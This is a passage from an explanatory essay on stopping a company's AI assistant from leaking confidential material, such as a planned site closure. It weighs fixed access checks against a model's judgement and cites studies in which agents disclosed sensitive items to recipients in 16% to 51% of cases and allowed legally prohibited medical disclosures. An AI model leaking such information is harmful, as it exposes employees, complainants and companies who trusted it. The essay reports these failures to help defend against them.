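That may be acceptable if each leak does little harm and somebody can correct it, for example if the assistant paraphrases a contract clause too closely for a colleague who may read the contract anyway. It isn't acceptable if one leak does all the damage, as with the complainant's name. Suppose employees ask 20 questions a day that could reveal the Northfield closure, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so. The chance that the secret survives ten working days is

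0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

Real errors aren't independent. One phrasing may fail every time, and a curious employee can keep trying until she finds it.

A fixed filter in front of the model reduces the number of mistakes even if the model's error rate stays the same. If the filter removes the restricted material behind 9,500 of the 10,000 questions, the model has to judge only the other 500 and makes about five mistakes a day, which people could review.

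### Fixed checks or a model's judgement

Bhatt and colleagues accept only fixed checks as reliable protection for confidential data. They call filters, learned defences and similar methods useful but "fundamentally insufficient", because each leaves some chance of a leak. They argue that a model can't tell an honest request for a revenue figure from a malicious one, since the words may be identical. The requests differ in who will receive the answer, which ordinary software can look up.

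They support this mainly by reasoning through attacks, but Thornton and colleagues measured how well models applied HIPAA to 214 disclosures from court cases. The most accurate model agreed with the courts 87.8% of the time, yet it allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited. Twenty is a small sample, but this result and the unstable labels are together good evidence against letting models decide who may receive a document. Neither is evidence that fixed checks can enforce every restriction a company cares about.

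The argument for using a model's judgement starts with those other restrictions. *Permit* argues that conventional access control determines what reaches a model but does little to control how the model uses it. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to write to somebody on a user's behalf. The user's files usually contained four items the recipient needed and four the recipient shouldn't get, such as the lowest price the user would accept in a negotiation. A filter based on the user's permissions would let all eight through. A filter based on the recipient's permissions could remove nearly everything, because people can't normally open each other's mailboxes. Separating the items the recipient needs from the others requires judging each one by its meaning.

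The nine models judged badly, disclosing at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate but left out nearly half of what the recipient needed. GPT-5 passed on 93% of the needed items but disclosed something sensitive in 28% of cases. Larger models and more reasoning didn't reliably help, though all nine models are now old. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports that instructing OpenAI's o3 to check whether each disclosure suits its context cut its leak rate from 17.4% to 7.3% in one test and from 24.3% to 6.7% in another. About 16% of cases still leaked when the agent had three tools instead of two.

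The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If a recipient lacks access to a source, Bhatt and colleagues would let Alice approve its use in an email that she reviews before sending. They would exclude the source only if the assistant sends emails by itself. So they accept that some disclosures need judgement, but want a person to exercise it. Human review is safer for one important email, but this advantage is much smaller by the fiftieth approval request of the day.

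For Dana's company, the useful question is whether somebody can write a restriction down as a list or a simple test before anyone asks a question. If so, a fixed check should enforce it:

| What the owner wants to control | Where to enforce it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and opening a file | Before | Check the current settings for the person and the assistant |
| Passing an answer on | Before | Use only sources that every recipient may open |
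| Summarising salaries | Before | Calculate the averages in ordinary software and give the model only those |
| Combining named files | Before | Keep a record of what each person has received |
| Quoting | After | Compare the wording with the source |
| Inferring a secret | After | Ask a model that knows the secret to judge the answer |

Only the last row needs a model's judgement. The directors could set that model to refuse in doubtful cases, and accept that Dana will sometimes get no answer to a harmless question about parking at Northfield. Even then, they should rely on it only for a few weeks before they announce the closure, not for a year.
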